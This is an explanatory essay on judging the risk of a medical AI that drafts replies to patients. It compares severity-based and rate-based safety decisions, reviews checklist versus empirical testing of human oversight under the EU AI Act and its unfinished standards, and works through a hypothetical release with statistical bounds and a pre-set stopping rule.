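Some medical device specialists conclude that manufacturers should stop estimating how likely use errors are. Manufacturers traditionally rated each possible error for likelihood and severity, then multiplied the two ratings to decide whether the error needed a fix. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, calls this method outdated. An engineer can find the failure rate of a switch by operating it for weeks, but nobody can ask 10,000 people to program an infusion pump to count the few who make a rare mistake. People's guesses about the likelihood can differ by several orders of magnitude.

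The article therefore recommends using severity alone to decide whether an error needs a safeguard, whether it happens once in 100 uses or once in 10,000. Likelihood can help afterwards in judging the remaining risk. According to the article, though, severity can be hard to rate too, since a needlestick may cause brief pain or a fatal infection.

The opposite view is that a regulator should not approve a product without a numerical limit on its failure rate, such as aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement. The argument is that no product is free of severe hazards, so "safe enough" has to refer to a rate. Safeguards also have drawbacks. If the message tool showed a warning for every error that could kill someone, doctors would see warnings on most drafts and would soon dismiss them unread.

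Both approaches are hard to apply to an AI whose possible errors nobody can list. A team has to list the severe errors before it can design them all out. That is laborious but possible for a glucose meter, where MedTech Intelligence finds dozens of potential errors in inserting a test strip. An AI that drafts replies to patients can be wrong about any drug, symptom or test result, in any wording. Severity is also little help in setting priorities, because almost any message could come from someone who is seriously ill.

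The severity approach works better if the team applies it to what the AI may do instead of to each error it might make. If the tool never drafts a reply to a message that mentions chest pain, no wrong draft about chest pain can reach a patient. This safeguard depends only on recognising those messages, so it works even for errors nobody had imagined.

A numerical bound from a seeded study leaves out errors nobody thought of. Random audits of real replies can include them, but only after release, when patients are already exposed. Any such bound is also an average, so with a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 reviews, the failures could all be misspelt drug names or all be missed emergencies.

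For this kind of AI, it seems best to first use severity to decide which tasks it should not perform, then require a bound on dangerous failures in the rest. Ignoring likelihood is reasonable when a fix is easy and removes the hazard. But severity alone is not enough to decide on release when the only available fix is a human reviewer who sometimes misses things.

### Checklists, tests and unfinished standards

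Regulators face a similar choice about what evidence of oversight to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a system complies with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been adequately trained and made aware of automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the AI correctly.

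A checklist takes little effort to complete, but a product can pass it even if its overseers miss most errors. Every physician in the patient-message study could have attended a course on automation bias and still overlooked the child's ketoacidosis. Langer and colleagues add that no checklist can be complete, because it could always include more items on overseers' skills or on how long they may work without a break.

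Their main concern about empirical tests is the cost. A company needs people who can design and interpret studies with human participants, and reliable conclusions often take more than one study. Results may not carry over between settings, since supervising a vehicle requires staying alert for long periods, while supervising a hiring system may require training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, and whether a software update or a change of staff calls for a new one. For some requirements, such as fairness, people do not agree on the right answer.

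Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist does not give clear results. That condition seems too weak, because a checklist can give a clear result that has nothing to do with the miss rate. It would be better to require a test whenever a missed error could cause serious harm, and to use the checklist for things an auditor can verify by looking, such as the stop button.

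They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. Small firms, however, would not know whether they comply.

The standards are still unfinished. The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. DIN's published contents list has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so the drafters evidently do not consider awareness sufficient. But both clauses start on the same page as the next topic, which leaves little room to specify sample sizes or a maximum miss rate.

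A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. In October 2026 only one such standard existed, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament keeps up to date. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

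To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that some AI standards can skip the final formal vote if the public comment stage goes well. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If this applies to the oversight draft, criticism of its clause on testing might not change the first edition.

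The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance to organisations of all types. Public comment on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), closed in February 2026. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both oversight standards as under development. For now, a manufacturer has to choose and justify its own test.

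### One product from first test to release

A hypothetical tool drafts replies to patients' messages. Before any testing, the manufacturer and a hospital group agree to define a dangerous error as one that could seriously harm the patient if the doctor sends it. They will release the tool everywhere only if they can show, with 95% confidence, that doctors let a dangerous error through in fewer than 1 in 2,000 reviews. They will start a limited release only if pre-release studies support the same limit.

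Clinicians then check 4,000 drafts that the AI has written for stored messages and find 20 dangerous errors. The AI's error rate is therefore about 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.31% to 0.77%. The later stages go as follows:

| Stage | Result | Claim that the result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded study | 12 of 20 doctors miss an omitted instruction | In a test like this, doctors miss 36% to 81% of such omissions |
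| Retest with a new screen | 2 of 20 new doctors miss it | The new screen reduces misses of such omissions in the test |
| One-surprise study | 2 of 40 doctors miss the error | Oversight fails in fewer than 1 in 770 reviews, if the errors and conditions are typical |
| Repeat with a safeguard | 1 of 40 new doctors misses the error | Oversight fails in fewer than 1 in 2,200 reviews, on the same condition |
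| Limited release | 1 failure in 9,500 audited reviews | These doctors let through fewer than 1 dangerous error per 2,000 reviews during the release |

In the seeded study, each doctor reviews 18 drafts, four of which contain different kinds of error. The team has decided to redesign the screen if more than three of the 20 doctors miss any one kind. Only the omission exceeds this limit, with 12 misses. The new screen lists the patient's symptoms beside the draft and asks the doctor what the patient should do if they get worse. With this screen, two doctors miss the omission. If the new screen made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about once in 450 such comparisons. Neither result is an estimate of the overall failure rate.

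**The one-surprise study.** Forty new doctors each work through a long run of correct drafts before they meet a single dangerous error, taken from the 20 that the clinicians found. Two of them miss it. The observed miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 16.9%. To get a bound on the failure rate, the team multiplies the upper ends of the two intervals:

0.77% × 16.9% = 0.13%, or about 1 in 770

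Each upper end has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so their product has at most a 5% chance. The best estimate, 0.5% × 5%, or 1 failure in 4,000 reviews, would meet the requirement, but the product of the upper ends does not.

A convenient prior could have hidden this problem. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the upper end for the miss rate would have fallen from 16.9% to about 5.1%, and the bound on the failure rate to roughly 1 in 2,500, so the tool would have gone straight to release. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, the bound on the failure rate would have been about 1 in 930, and the tool would still not have qualified for release.

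The team could test more doctors, but it would need roughly 1,000 of them to meet the requirement if they also missed 5% of the errors. It decides to change the product instead, adding software that withholds the draft when it finds symptoms that may need urgent care, so the doctor has to write the reply without it.

In the original 4,000 messages, the software withholds 600 drafts, including 15 of the 20 with dangerous errors. The team developed the software with those errors in mind, so this result probably overstates how well it works. On 4,000 new messages, the software again withholds 600 drafts, and clinicians find five dangerous errors among the remaining 3,400. The upper end for the AI's error rate is now 0.34%.

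The doctors' earlier miss rate no longer applies, because the errors the software misses may also be harder for doctors to spot. The team therefore repeats the one-surprise study with the ten errors the software missed in the two sets of messages, showing each to four new doctors. One of the 40 doctors misses the error, so the upper end for the miss rate is 13.2% and the bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 2,200. That is low enough for a limited release, but ten errors is a small sample, and doctors may be less careful at work than in a study. The team must also check that doctors do not make more mistakes on the 600 messages they now answer without a draft.

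**The limited release.** One hundred doctors use the tool and review 20,000 drafts a month. Each month, independent doctors audit a random 2,000 of these reviews. The team writes down the stopping rule before the first day:

1. The release lasts until the auditors have checked 9,500 reviews, which takes just under five months.
2. If they find no more than one failure, the tool can go to other hospitals.
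3. At the second failure, or if any patient suffers serious harm because of a wrong draft, the hospital switches the tool off.
4. If the manufacturer replaces the model, the count starts again.

A tool that fails in 1 of 2,000 reviews has only a 5% chance of passing this test. The team could have chosen a shorter test with 5,990 audits and no failures allowed, which gives the same protection. But a good tool that fails in 1 of 10,000 reviews would pass the shorter test only 55% of the time, compared with 75% for the longer one.

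The team must not switch between the two tests after it starts. Suppose it planned to pass the tool if 6,000 audits found no failure, but it found one and extended the test to 9,500. Under this approach, a tool with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would have a 7.6% chance of passing, because it would have two opportunities to pass. Extending the test after every disappointing result would raise this chance further.

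The rule limits the damage from a bad tool but does not prevent it. If oversight failed in 1 of 300 reviews, the auditors would need an average of about 600 audits, or nine days, to find the second failure. By then, the doctors would have let through about 20 dangerous errors. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 2,200, which the studies could not exclude, the full release of 95,000 reviews could include 43 failures. The hospital should explicitly accept this risk or have a second doctor check replies before they go out, at least in the first weeks.

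In this example, the auditors find one failure in the third month and no more after that. The upper bound is just under 1 in 2,000, and the tool passes. Because the auditors chose the reviews at random, the bound holds for these 100 doctors even if a few of them account for most of the failures. It may not hold for doctors elsewhere, who may be busier or treat different patients. The bound is also correct only if the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 80%, it rises to about 1 in 1,600 and the tool does not pass, so the team has to test the auditors with known failures before the release begins.

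If the auditors had found a second failure, the team could have added another safeguard and started a new count. It could also have argued that the limit of 1 in 2,000 was stricter than necessary and proposed a looser one. Changing the limit may sometimes be right, but the hospital should treat it as a new decision, made by people who know that the tool failed the old test.
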